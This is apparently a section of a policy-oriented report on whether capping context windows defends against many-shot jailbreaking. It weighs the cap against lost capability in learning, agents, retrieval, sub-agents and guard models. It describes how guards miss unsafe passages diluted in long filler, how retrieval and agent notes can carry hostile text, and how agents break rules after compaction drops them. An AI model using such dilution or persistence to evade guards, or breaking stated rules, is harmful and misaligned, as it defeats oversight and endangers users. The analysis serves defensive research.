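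Many tasks gain little from a long list of examples. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy peaked with four worked examples, then levelled off and declined. On school mathematics and science questions, accuracy also rose sharply with a few examples and then stopped rising. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes gains on standard machine-learning tasks that often level off after a handful of examples.

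Sorting bank messages was an exception. In Upasani and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B kept improving until it had 50 to 70 examples of each of the 77 kinds of message, or 3,850 to 5,390 examples in all. At 24 tokens each, these examples take up roughly 92,000 to 129,000 tokens.

Studies disagree about whether longer prompts improve translation. Zou and colleagues saw no clear trend as they lengthened the prompts for 12 models to as much as 128,000 tokens, and Upasani and colleagues found small gains. Lu and colleagues found larger gains, but mostly in languages that were unfamiliar to the models. Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, tested Javanese and Sundanese on two models with million-token windows. Most of the improvement had come by about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens, but quality fell in the second half of the window, occasionally below its level with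 no examples. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may use long prompts better.

The broadest test also suggests that a moderate cap would reduce performance very little on most of these tasks. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) covers 18 datasets in translation, summarisation, reasoning and classification, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. Performance rose as examples were added, levelled off, and generally began to fall once the examples filled more than a quarter of the window. The researchers repeated examples when they ran out of new ones, which may have made the decline steeper.

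Gemini wrote extra examples for the tasks that had too few, and adding 1,500 of them raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score from 0.574 to 0.601. The best-scoring enlarged set filled less than 3% of the model's 2-million-token window, or under 60,000 tokens. A cap of 60,000 tokens would not have lowered the scores on those tasks, but a cap of 4,000 would have removed most of the examples.

### When the long text is the task

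Any page of a document may contain something the user needs. If a million tokens hold about 1,500 pages, a window capped at 32,000 tokens holds about 48. A lawyer looking for one clause in a 300-page contract could search for the right passage and send only that. To check whether any clause contradicts another, though, the lawyer would have to divide the contract and compare the parts, because there is no single passage to search for.

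The capability a model loses under a cap depends on how well it used the longer text. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), an evaluation by the developers of a compaction product, reports how often models correctly answered questions about a long history. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 59.2% with a million-token window and 55.9% with 32,000 tokens. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 54.4% with 64,000 tokens and 51.5% with 32,000. LFM2.5 1.2B, a much smaller model, scored higher with the shorter window, at 24.7% with 16,000 tokens and 17.6% with 32,000. The two larger models lost little accuracy, but neither was very reliable even with the longer window.

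A model's own reasoning also takes up space in the context window. Even with the largest permitted input, OpenAI's limits for GPT-6.2 Astra leave 128,000 tokens of the window free, four times the size of an entire 32,000-token window. Chung and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by switching it off while keeping the same 128 examples in the prompt. Qwen3 14B's score fell from 73% to 66% in geometry and from 91% to 88% in number theory. Its score on questions about detective stories did not change.

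Examples and reasoning can partly replace each other. When Qwen3 14B was given 128 geometry examples instead of 16, it wrote 24% less reasoning. A context limit that removes examples could therefore leave the model needing more room for reasoning, although the examples took up far more space than they saved on any single question.

For large programs, more text in the window doesn't always help. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, gave two models 64,000 tokens of code that included every file needed for a repair, and asked for the whole repair in one attempt. Qwen3-Coder 30B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Their answers referred to files that didn't exist or gave the wrong line numbers. GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of a sample of 100 bugs when it worked as an agent that could run commands and read the code step by step.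 Both are small models, so these results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. They do suggest that a coding agent needs a long window more to keep track of its own work than to hold the whole program.

### Agents with different context budgets

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of what agents lose. An agent based on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tried to repair or extend real programs, and automated tests checked whether it had succeeded. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro consist mainly of repairs, while FeatureBench requires new features. In the condition shown here, the software kept the full conversation in the prompt and ended the attempt when the window was full.

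| Benchmark | Context window | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 tokens | 43 of 169 (25%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 tokens | 76 of 169 (45%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 tokens | 102 of 169 (60%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 tokens | 31 of 316 (10%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 262,144 tokens | 101 of 316 (32%) |
| FeatureBench | 47,104 tokens | 2 of 183 (1%) |
| FeatureBench | 262,144 tokens | 5 of 183 (3%) |

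With the smallest window, the agent failed more than half of the Verified tasks it could otherwise solve. With a window of about 49,000 tokens, it failed more than two-thirds of the Pro tasks it could otherwise solve. Fewer than 1% of attempts filled the largest window, so a larger one would hardly have helped.

Some attempts ran out of context before the agent had changed any code, which Lewis calls "stopping while reading". This failure is particularly wasteful because the user pays for the reading but gets no repair.

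These figures probably overstate how much a limit would reduce performance on a typical coding job. Lewis chose the Pro tasks because they required a lot of reading, and software that shortened old tool results recovered much of the loss. The runs with different window sizes also took place at different times, while the software was changing, so window size may not explain the whole difference. Each task had only one attempt per condition, with a 480-second time limit on the Verified tasks. Lewis did not test the leading commercial models.

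Comparisons between different agents show a weaker link between window size and success. *SWE-MeM* (2026) lists a 4-billion-parameter agent that learned to manage its memory within 32,000 tokens and solved 43.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while an 8-billion-parameter agent with a 128,000-token limit solved 42.2%. The models and training differ, so this comparison can't show what either agent would lose under a tighter limit, but it does show that an agent with a small window can still get competitive results.

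Results are similarly mixed for agents that search for information. In *ContextBudget* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter agent specially trained to work within 8,000 tokens answered 14.7% of questions on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, while a 235-billion-parameter model with 128,000 tokens answered 13.6%. Both scores are low. Agents without a method for managing their context kept up only on simple tasks with a large enough context budget.

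A larger shared store can make agents less accurate. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes pairs of search agents that exchange findings through a common store. Depending on how the system combined their answers, accuracy was between 53% and 60% when the store was limited to 32,000 tokens, and between 36% and 39% when the limit was 128,000. Old and irrelevant material crowded the larger store. A limit of 16,000 also reduced accuracy, because it cut off useful evidence. The experiment changed the size of the store, not the agents' own context windows, so it supports keeping shared notes short more than it supports capping everything an agent reads.

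### A coding agent with 32,000 tokens

Suppose a company limits its coding agent's context window to 32,000 tokens instead of 200,000, and a programmer asks the agent to fix a bug. The table adds up the material that would be useful to keep in the window.

| Material | Tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and project rules | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Descriptions of tools | 8,000 | 13,000 |
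| Bug report | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| Space for reasoning and the next reply | 8,000 | 22,000 |
| First source file | 5,000 | 27,000 |
| One long tool result | 7,000 | 34,000 |
| Seven more source files | 35,000 | 69,000 |
| Other search results and command output | 30,000 | 99,000 |
| The agent's earlier replies and edits | 20,000 | 119,000 |
| History from the previous bug | 13,000 | 132,000 |

Most of these sizes are assumptions, but two are partly based on measurements. One tool result in Lewis's experiment was 26,684 characters long, or roughly 7,000 tokens. In *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair several bugs in succession, carrying the conversation from one bug to the next added 10,000 to 16,000 tokens to the largest prompt.

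Everything in the table fits into 200,000 tokens, with 68,000 to spare. With 32,000, the agent runs out of space at the first long tool result. These things no longer fit:

- The rest of the tool result, which may include the error message that identifies the fault.
- The other seven files, so the agent can't check whether a change in one breaks another.
- Its earlier searches and test results, so it may repeat work it has already done.
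- Its record of failed repairs, so it may try the same one again.
- What it learned from the previous bug, even if both have the same cause.

The items in the first four rows take up 22,000 tokens whatever the size of the window. That leaves 178,000 tokens for the work in the large window and 10,000 in the small one. Cutting the window by 84% therefore shrinks the agent's working space by 94%. A product with many connected tools would lose even more. If the unofficial figures for Claude Code are right, the files, skills and tool descriptions that it can restore after compaction would fill a 32,000-token window more than twice over.

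Records of real coding agents suggest where the loss becomes serious. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a verifier, a model that reads the full record of an agent's attempt and judges whether the repair is likely to work. The table shows how many records fitted into the verifier's window and, in the last column, the success rate when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each task.

| Verifier's window | Records that fit | Success rate |
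|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 tokens | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 tokens | 100% | 74.4% |

Only one record in eight fitted into 32,000 tokens, but nearly nine in ten fitted into 64,000. Other agents produce much shorter records. In Raju and colleagues' tests, the average record was below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and successful attempts tended to be shorter than failed ones. Their agent used a simple command line, and their models fixed about 30% of the bugs at best. Harder bugs take longer, so the shorter successful attempts don't show that a tight limit would have helped.

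Unlike a verifier, which needs the whole record, an agent can also discard old text as it works, so some of the longer attempts might have succeeded in a smaller window. But these records come from single bug repairs, and an agent that works for a day on one large task will produce far more text.

For this kind of agent, a limit that leaves most work intact is too high to stop the original many-shot attack. A cap of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 237 examples of 270 tokens each. With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 answered between 39% and 73% of harmful requests, depending on the category. A cap of 32,000 would have been too small for seven out of eight of the coding records, yet it still leaves room for 118 examples. With 128, Claude 2.0 answered between 29% and 64%. Newer models resist the attack better, so the same cap would prevent fewer harmful answers while restricting the agent's work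 just as much.

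## How far shorter contexts can be made to do the same work

Supporters of a limit can reply that a long window is worth less than its size suggests, because models use much of it badly. That was a fair description in 2024. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from that year. *Lost in the Middle* found that models did worse when the key information was in the middle of a long text. RULER, a set of long-text tests, found that most models' effective context was rarely more than half the advertised window. In 2025 a report by the database company Chroma called the decline in quality "context rot". These findings are consistent with the behaviour of the agents that lost the ability to do even harmless tasks as their prompts filled up.

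The leading models of late 2026 have overcome some of these problems, so the reply is now weaker. A better argument for a limit is that other methods can now do much of the same work in a short window.

### Three tests of effective context

A model's effective context length depends on the task. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B found a planted fact every time in 28,000 tokens, but when it had to follow a changing value through six steps, it succeeded about 30% of the time at 16,000 tokens.

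Finding planted facts is the easiest kind of test. A harder version, MRCR, hides eight similar items in a long conversation, such as several poems on one subject, and asks the model to reproduce a particular one. The table shows scores from 2026. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from OpenAI, and the others from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. The two companies use their own versions of the test, so small differences between their figures mean little.

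| Model | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 to 512,000 | 512,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.3% | – | 26.6% (at 1 million) |

Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely worked for searching a long record beyond 128,000 tokens, so capping its context window at that length would have removed little useful capability. The same cap would remove much more from GPT-6 Astra, which still works almost perfectly beyond that length.

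Combining many facts is harder than finding one. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of links between points in a network and asks the model which points can be reached from a given start. Google DeepMind reports that between 256,000 and 1 million tokens, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2%, Gemini 4 Argon 84.2%, GPT-6 Astra 71.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%. Astra can find almost any single item in a very long text, but it makes many more mistakes when it has to connect items.

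The hardest tests require reasoning over the whole text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) joined many short texts together and asked questions such as which category was the most common. The texts weren't labelled, so the model had to categorise each one and then count. Most of the 2025 models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. Labelling each text with its correct category raised scores by at most 11 points, so the main difficulty was keeping track of so many items.

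In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave GPT-5.4 both kinds of test at the same lengths. It scored 95% on the RULER tasks at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens, but its score on Oolong fell from 72% to 48% over the same range.

Some Oolong questions went unanswered for reasons that had little to do with understanding. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no answer to 64% of the questions because its reasoning used up the output limit. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%, often describing the task as impossible. A model that planned its reasoning better might do well at lengths where these two failed.

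Realistic work over long records is still difficult for the newest models. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical files like those insurers review. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate at 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 41.7%. The difficulty of the medicine may explain some of the failures, so the scores don't show how much a shorter file would help.

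### How little of a long text a question may need

Qin and colleagues collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and marked the evidence that each answer depended on. They then measured two properties:

scope = tokens of evidence / tokens in the whole text

dispersion = other text between the first and last piece of evidence / all the other text

Suppose a contract of 100,000 tokens has two relevant clauses of 300 tokens each, one starting at token 5,000 and the other at token 90,000. The clauses total 600 tokens, so the scope is 0.6%. The text between them makes up 84,700 of the remaining 99,400 tokens, so the dispersion is 0.85. If the clauses were next to each other, the dispersion would be zero.

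The median scope was 0.66%, or about 700 tokens in a text of typical length. A tiny window would therefore be large enough for at least half of these questions, if something could find the right passages first. But the evidence was in one continuous block for only 11% of the questions.

Qin and colleagues report that added length hurts performance mainly when the evidence is extensive or widely scattered. On average across four models, including the small Qwen3.5-4B, moving from a fairly short to a fairly long text within the same task lowered the predicted score by 2.0 percentage points when the evidence was scattered and by 1.1 when it was close together. They call the decline for scattered evidence sharp, but it is modest. Long windows therefore seem to work better than the phrase "context rot" implies, at least up to 256,000 tokens.

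### Retrieving the relevant passages

Retrieval is the most common substitute for a long window. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the software scores each passage by how many words it shares with the question or how close it is in meaning, then puts the best few in the prompt for the model to answer from. Ten passages of 500 tokens take up 5,000 tokens, regardless of the size of the collection they come from.

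Searching for relevant passages works well when the answer is in a few places and the question resembles the text around it. It works less well when the answer depends on finding every relevant passage, because a search returns the closest matches without showing how many others it missed. Part of the Oolong benchmark uses transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, with questions such as how many spells the players cast. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search and the ability to run code, for up to five steps. With one transcript of 55,000 tokens, it scored 16 points lower than when it read the whole text. With two transcripts, it scored nearly 18 points lower.

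### Choosing a few good examples

Retrieval can also choose examples for in-context learning. Bertsch and colleagues (2024) tested versions of Llama 2 with random examples and with examples that a keyword search selected for each question. The table shows the best accuracy on the five sorting tasks.

| Task | 4,096-token window, selected | 80,000-token window, random | 80,000-token window, selected |
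|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question, broad | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Type of question, detailed | 79% | 77% | 84% |
| Requests to a digital assistant | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| Bank customers' messages | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| Requests on mixed subjects | 88% | 89% | 94% |

The small window with selected examples gave better results than the large window with random ones on four of the five tasks. Selecting examples raised the small window's accuracy on bank messages from 56% to 93%. This is strong evidence that a tight cap doesn't have to ruin performance on this kind of work.

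Selecting examples for each question helps less when the window is already large. On bank messages, its advantage over random choice fell from 51.5 points with one example to 4.9 points with 1,500. Selection also adds work, because the model has to process a new set of examples for every question, while a provider can process a fixed set once and reuse the result. It also requires a large store of labelled examples to select from.

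Selecting examples helps less on other tasks. On summaries of conversations, selected examples sometimes did worse than random ones, and Zou and colleagues found that the choice of examples mattered little in mathematics.

### Whether the examples need to be read together

A model normally processes each example using all the earlier ones. Bertsch and colleagues restricted this in a version of Llama 2 with a 32,000-token window. They divided the examples into blocks, and the model could process each example using only its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block. For the final question, the model could still use all the examples.

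When the examples were read in separate blocks of 50, the model kept 95% of its normal performance on bank messages, and the other tasks gave similar results. With blocks of fewer than 10, performance fell almost to zero. The benefit of many examples therefore doesn't seem to depend on reading them all together, although each example needs to be read alongside some others. Those others should also come from varied categories, because sorting the examples by category lowered accuracy by 25.7 points in a test with 1,169 examples.

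A window the size of one block would be too small. An example in a late block can draw on up to 199 examples, or about 5,400 tokens of bank messages, and, more importantly, the final question needs access to every block. If a provider cut the window to 5,400 tokens, the final question would lose access to most of the examples, a loss the experiment avoided.

The finding supports a way to process long prompts with less computation, but it does not directly support a shorter limit. The method also offers no obvious protection, since an attacker's final request could still draw on every harmful example in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues did not test it on jailbreaks.

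Their explanation of the result is more useful to supporters of a limit. They argue that the model mostly looks up relevant examples as it answers, and learns little from comparing the examples with one another. If so, software can find the useful examples in advance and send only those, as it did in the selection tests. The evidence comes mainly from sorting tasks on small, old models, so it may not apply to examples that teach a method.

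### Keeping a long task in a short window

Compaction, clearing old tool results and saving notes can all shorten the history in an agent's context window. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a repair failed or how a component behaves. Repeated compaction summarises earlier summaries, so a lost detail can't be recovered unless the original text is stored.

Clearing old tool results takes less compute than compaction because no model has to write a summary. Sandlund cites two studies from 2025 in which clearing did about as well as summarising, and Lewis's results with coding agents are consistent with this. The agent may have to run a tool again if it later needs the deleted result.

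Saved notes stay outside the context window until the agent opens them. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 uses its own notes to improve its output in tasks that run to millions of tokens.

For counting, a short running tally can work better than the full text. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a system that goes through records in order and updates a tally with a fixed size of about 2 kilobytes. A Qwen model that received the finished tally got 89% of the questions right, compared with 93% when it received an exact count. In a separate comparison on 174 tasks, reading all the records at once never scored above 43.1%. But the system needs to be told what to count before it starts, so a different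 question requires a new pass through the records.

A more elaborate memory can hurt an agent's performance. *MemReread* (2026) tested two small agents on counting and tracking tasks. An agent that read the text in pieces and kept a memory did better than the same kind of model without one. An agent that could also search its old memories did worse, apparently because the retrieved material disrupted its count.

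### Splitting the reading among sub-agents

A sub-agent is a fresh copy of a model, or a smaller model, that receives one part of a task in its own context window. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the long text outside the model and told the model the text's length. The model then wrote short programs to inspect the text, split it up and send pieces to sub-agents, and combined their answers.

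The table compares this with other methods. The main model was GPT-5, and smaller models did the summarising and the sub-agents' work. Amounts in brackets are the average cost per question.

| Method | Questions about code | Research over 1,000 documents | Oolong counting | Comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
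| Direct reading | 24% ($0.13) | 0% | 44% ($0.14) | 0.1% ($0.16) |
| Keyword search | 22% ($0.06) | 51% ($0.71) | 38% ($0.61) | 24.7% ($0.75) |
| Compaction | 58% ($1.31) | 70.5% ($0.57) | 46% ($0.13) | 0.1% ($0.13) |
| Sub-agents | 62% ($0.11) | 91.3% ($0.99) | 56% ($0.43) | 58% ($0.33) |

Direct reading scored poorly in the first two columns partly because many of the texts were too long for GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because those texts fitted in the window. Sub-agents scored 12 points higher than direct reading on counting, but cost three times as much. On the task that required comparing every pair of items, direct reading and compaction scored close to zero, while sub-agents scored above 50%.

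Prices varied widely between questions. On the counting task, the standard deviation was $0.85, twice the average, so a few questions must have been very expensive. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of these experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that the models could start redundant sub-agents, which caused long delays and sharply increased the number of tokens used.

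Sandlund tested a tight cap, whereas Zhang and colleagues did not shorten GPT-5's own window. He trained a model with 35 billion parameters to work in windows of 8,000 tokens and gave it two tools, one to read part of a document and one to start a copy of itself. For counting, each agent splits its section in half and passes the halves to other agents, until the pieces are small enough to read. The agents then pass their answers back up and merge them. When order matters, each agent reads one piece, updates a running result and passes that result to the next agent.

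The table compares these agents with GPT-5.4, which read each document whole in a window of a million tokens.

| Document length | RULER, 8,000-token agents | RULER, GPT-5.4 | Oolong, 8,000-token agents | Oolong, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 95% | 95% | 61% | 72% |
| 40,000 | 93% | 95% | 54% | 60% |
| 80,000 | 89% | 95% | 56% | 54% |
| 160,000 | 87% | 93% | 46% | 56% |
| 320,000 | 86% | 95% | 47% | 48% |

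Sandlund concludes that the agents match GPT-5.4 on Oolong once a document exceeds 40,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens they scored nine points lower, but with 30 questions at each length, that is a difference of about three questions. This is the best evidence that a model with a very tight cap could still handle long documents. However, it covers only two benchmarks with short, checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about writing or programming.

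The losses on RULER were concentrated in a few tasks. The agents found planted facts every time, even in 320,000 tokens. Their score for following a chain of values fell from 100% to 64%, and their score for naming the most common words fell from 100% to 18%. On the common-words task, the agents passed shortened lists upward, and these lists lost the correct words as the document grew. Sandlund trained the agents on documents of at most 14,000 tokens, so training on longer ones might reduce these losses.

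Models without special training used the same tools badly. GPT-5.4 sometimes tried to read the whole document in one window or passed the original question to a sub-agent unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the work more sensibly but started so many sub-agents that a test of 100 questions cost over $300.

### What splitting cannot recover

Each division of a text adds chances for error. If every agent reads about 4,000 tokens, a document of 320,000 needs 80 readers, plus 79 agents to divide the work and merge the answers. Even if the merging is perfect and each reader is right 99% of the time, the chance that all 80 are right is 0.99^80, or about 45%. One mistake hardly matters in a rough count, but it could reverse the answer to a question like "does this contract ever allow early termination?"

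A model can read a long document more easily in smaller pieces. In *PARSER* (2026), whose agents read pieces in parallel, accuracy fell as the pieces got larger. But smaller pieces also separate more related information. *SPD-RAG* (2026) describes two resulting problems: a piece may make sense only with information from another piece, or two pieces may contradict each other. For example, a definition on page 3 of a contract can change the meaning of page 200, but nothing prompts the agent reading page 200 to look for it.

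*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) tested several tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens, split into pieces of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting did at least as well as the best result from reading the whole input at once on every task except identifying characters. The clues in that task depended on one another so heavily that the agent combining the partial answers would have needed nearly the whole text. No arrangement of short windows avoids this problem, because each partial answer has to leave out some of the information in its piece.

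The lawyer who wants to know whether any clause in a 300-page contract contradicts another shows what the extra reading can cost. The contract is about 200,000 tokens long. With windows of 8,000 tokens, an agent could compare two pieces of 3,000 tokens at a time and have room to reason. The contract has 67 such pieces, which make 2,211 pairs:

67 × 66 / 2 = 2,211

Comparing every pair of pieces means reading about 13.3 million tokens, which costs about $106 at $8 per million. Reading the whole contract once costs $1.60. Checking for contradictions that depend on three clauses in different places means comparing 47,905 combinations of three pieces, which costs about $3,450. The lawyer could instead have agents list what each clause requires and then compare the lists. That would be far cheaper, but the comparison would miss any condition left off a list.

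### Removed text can return

These substitutes weaken the link between the size of a window and the amount of an attacker's text that a system reads. Sandlund's agents have windows of 8,000 tokens, yet between them they read a document 40 times as long. If an attacker has hidden an instruction anywhere in that document, one of the agents will read it, and that agent's answer may pass the effect on to the agents above.

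Giving each agent a small window still protects against the original many-shot attack, but not against attacks short enough to fit. An 8,000-token window holds at most 29 examples of 270 tokens each, and even when given 32 examples, Claude 2.0 answered fewer than one in five harmful requests in every category.

Retrieval could make a short window more useful to an attacker. It selects the text that best matches the request, so an attacker who can add documents to the store can write them to match likely questions. If the store contains harmful examples, a harmful request would retrieve the ones closest to it. Those are the most likely to help the attack, because in Anthropic's tests the match between examples and request mattered most when there were few examples.

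Notes and searchable histories can delay the effect of an attack. An agent may copy a sentence from a hostile web page into its notes on Monday and read it again on Thursday, long after the page has left the window. GPT-6 Astra can search earlier context windows, which helps recover what compaction loses but can also bring back hostile text. A cap on each request would count the returning text towards the limit but would not identify it as coming from an outside source.

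To limit total exposure, a provider would have to add up everything all the agents read during a job, including text they read twice. A low cap on that total would also stop the agents from reading long documents in pieces, which would bring back the loss of capability that splitting was supposed to avoid.

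## How a limit affects a system's other safeguards

A model's refusals are often one of several protections. The system prompt may contain rules, and a guard model may check what users send and what the model answers. Guard models are much less accurate on long inputs, so a context limit can help them. But a limit that drops or summarises old text can remove a safety instruction, or the early messages that would have shown what a user was planning.

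### Guard models miss more in long inputs

Developers train and test guard models almost entirely on short text. *LongGuard* took short passages that earlier safety tests had labelled safe or unsafe, hid each one in neutral text from Wikipedia, and had 13 guard models with downloadable weights judge the whole text. On average, the guards caught 76% of the unsafe passages in texts of 256 words, but only 25% in texts of 32,768 words, or about 44,000 tokens. Their accuracy on safe passages fell by only about one percentage point, so the extra text mainly made the guards miss more harmful material.

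The average hides large differences between guards. The table shows the share of unsafe passages caught, with approximate token counts.

| Length of text | Average of 13 guards | GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | PolyGuard 7B | Llama Guard 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words (340 tokens) | 76% | 84% | 92% | 56% |
| 1,024 words (1,400 tokens) | 64% | 82% | 89% | 25% |
| 4,096 words (5,500 tokens) | 45% | 81% | 87% | 9% |
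| 16,384 words (22,000 tokens) | 33% | 79% | 74% | 7% |
| 32,768 words (44,000 tokens) | 25% | 69% | 50% | 7% |

Other kinds of filler had a similar effect. Detection by six of the guards fell by 33 to 41 points over the same range when the filler was chat conversations, computer code or Chinese text instead of English Wikipedia articles. None of the guards has more than 20 billion parameters, though, and leading companies' private guards may do better.

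### Dilution or length?

Adding harmless text lengthens the input and makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of it. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a second set of texts with no filler, repeating the unsafe passage until it reached the full length. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, a drop of 18 points, compared with 51 points with filler. Roughly a third of the drop with filler therefore comes from length and two-thirds from dilution.

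The guards' attention showed the same pattern. In the six guards that the researchers examined, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting level as the filler grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The share did not fall when they repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding filler.

Shortening a text helps a guard only if the unsafe part stays in. In texts of 8,000 words or more, the six guards caught 48% of unsafe passages. When the researchers hid all the filler, the figure rose to 70%. When they hid the unsafe passage and left an equally short piece of filler, it fell to 24%. Whether the unsafe part stays in matters a great deal if a system shortens the guard's copy but sends the full text to the main model, though not if a cap refuses long prompts, because the main model then never receives them.

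### Admitting only what the guard can check

Some guards can't process a long prompt in full. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) screened prompts with Llama Guard 2, which has a limit of 8,192 tokens. When a prompt was too long, their software cut out the middle so that the guard still received the instructions at the beginning and end of its own template. This keeps the guard working properly, but its verdict covers only part of the prompt. Llama Guard 2 could process at most 12% of a 70,000-token prompt, so a main model with a window large enough for the whole prompt would receive about 62,000 tokens that the guard hadn't checked.

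If L is the longest input a system admits and G is the longest input its guard can check, then:

unchecked text = L − G, or zero if L is no larger than G

A system should keep its context limit, L, at or below G, the most text its guard can check, because the guard would leave part of any longer input unchecked. If several guards must each approve the whole text, L should not exceed the smallest G.

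In practice G has no sharp edge, because detection declines gradually. Suppose a user gets a harmful answer only if the guard misses the request and the main model complies, and that these two failures are independent:

chance of a harmful answer = (1 − share caught) × chance that the model complies

Suppose the model complies with 10% of unsafe requests. With the average guard in the table, the chance of a harmful answer is 7.5% at 44,000 tokens, 5.5% at 5,500 and 2.4% at 340. Lowering the limit from 44,000 to 5,500 tokens prevents only about a quarter of the harmful answers, and a limit of 340 tokens is too short for most work. With GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the chance is 3.1% at the full 44,000 tokens. A provider with an average guard would therefore prevent more harmful answers by replacing it than by lowering the limit to 5,500 tokens, and users would keep the full context window.

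### Checking a long input in pieces

A system can also follow the rule without a short limit by splitting each input into pieces the guard can handle. *LongGuard* uses pieces of 64 to 512 words and rejects the whole input if the guard flags any piece.

Checking prompts in pieces worked very well against many-shot jailbreaking. Six guards caught 93% of the shortest prompts but only 39% of the longest when they read each prompt whole. Every guard caught all 320 prompts when it checked them in pieces. The method did less well on harmful requests that the researchers hid in harmless text, as in Shah and colleagues' attack. It raised detection of these requests from 65% to 81%.

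The main cost is false alarms, which rose from 17% of safe texts to 29%. Ordinary documents might do worse, because the researchers had already removed any Wikipedia passage that a guard flagged. The number of pieces matters too. If the guard wrongly flags a share f of safe pieces, and its errors are independent, a safe document of N pieces faces this risk:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)^N

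A guard that checks text in 256-word pieces would split a 70,000-token contract into about 206 of them. Even if it wrongly flags only one piece in 1,000, the contract has a 19% chance of rejection. That is a serious nuisance for a law firm, but a 32,000-token cap would reject the contract every time.

Like sub-agents, a guard that reads in pieces can miss harm that depends on two distant passages. The researchers' other remedy keeps the text whole and sharpens the attention of the few parts of the guard that respond most strongly to unsafe text. On a score from 0 to 100 that counts both missed harm and false alarms, this raised the six guards' average from 65 to 76, compared with 82 for checking in pieces. It uses little extra computing, but the provider needs access to the guard's internals.

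### How shortening removes instructions

A cap that refuses long inputs leaves the system's instructions in place, but truncation and compaction may remove them. Unless its developers have made an exception, software that drops the oldest text will drop the system prompt first, and the bookshop's assistant would lose its rule about what to discuss. Compaction can also lose a rule if the summary leaves it out.

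In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often compacting an agent's history leads it to break a rule. Each test session stated a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continued with routine work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, never broke a rule while the full history was in the window. After compaction, they broke one in 30% of sessions. The rate varied from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

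A further test on GLM-5.1 shows that the missing rule caused the violations. The model never broke the rule when its long history still contained it. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Keeping only the most recent text was the worst of four methods of shortening, with violations in 38% of sessions. A method that kept the first turn as well as the latest text had none, because the rule was in the first turn. Truncating from the middle is therefore safer for instructions than truncating from the start, although it's a poor way to prepare text for a guard.

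The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule came from. In a test of three models, compaction caused no violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's standing instruction, and by 45 when it came from saved memory. Some software now protects the system prompt, as Microsoft's Agent Framework does during compaction, but this doesn't protect rules that arrive later in the conversation.

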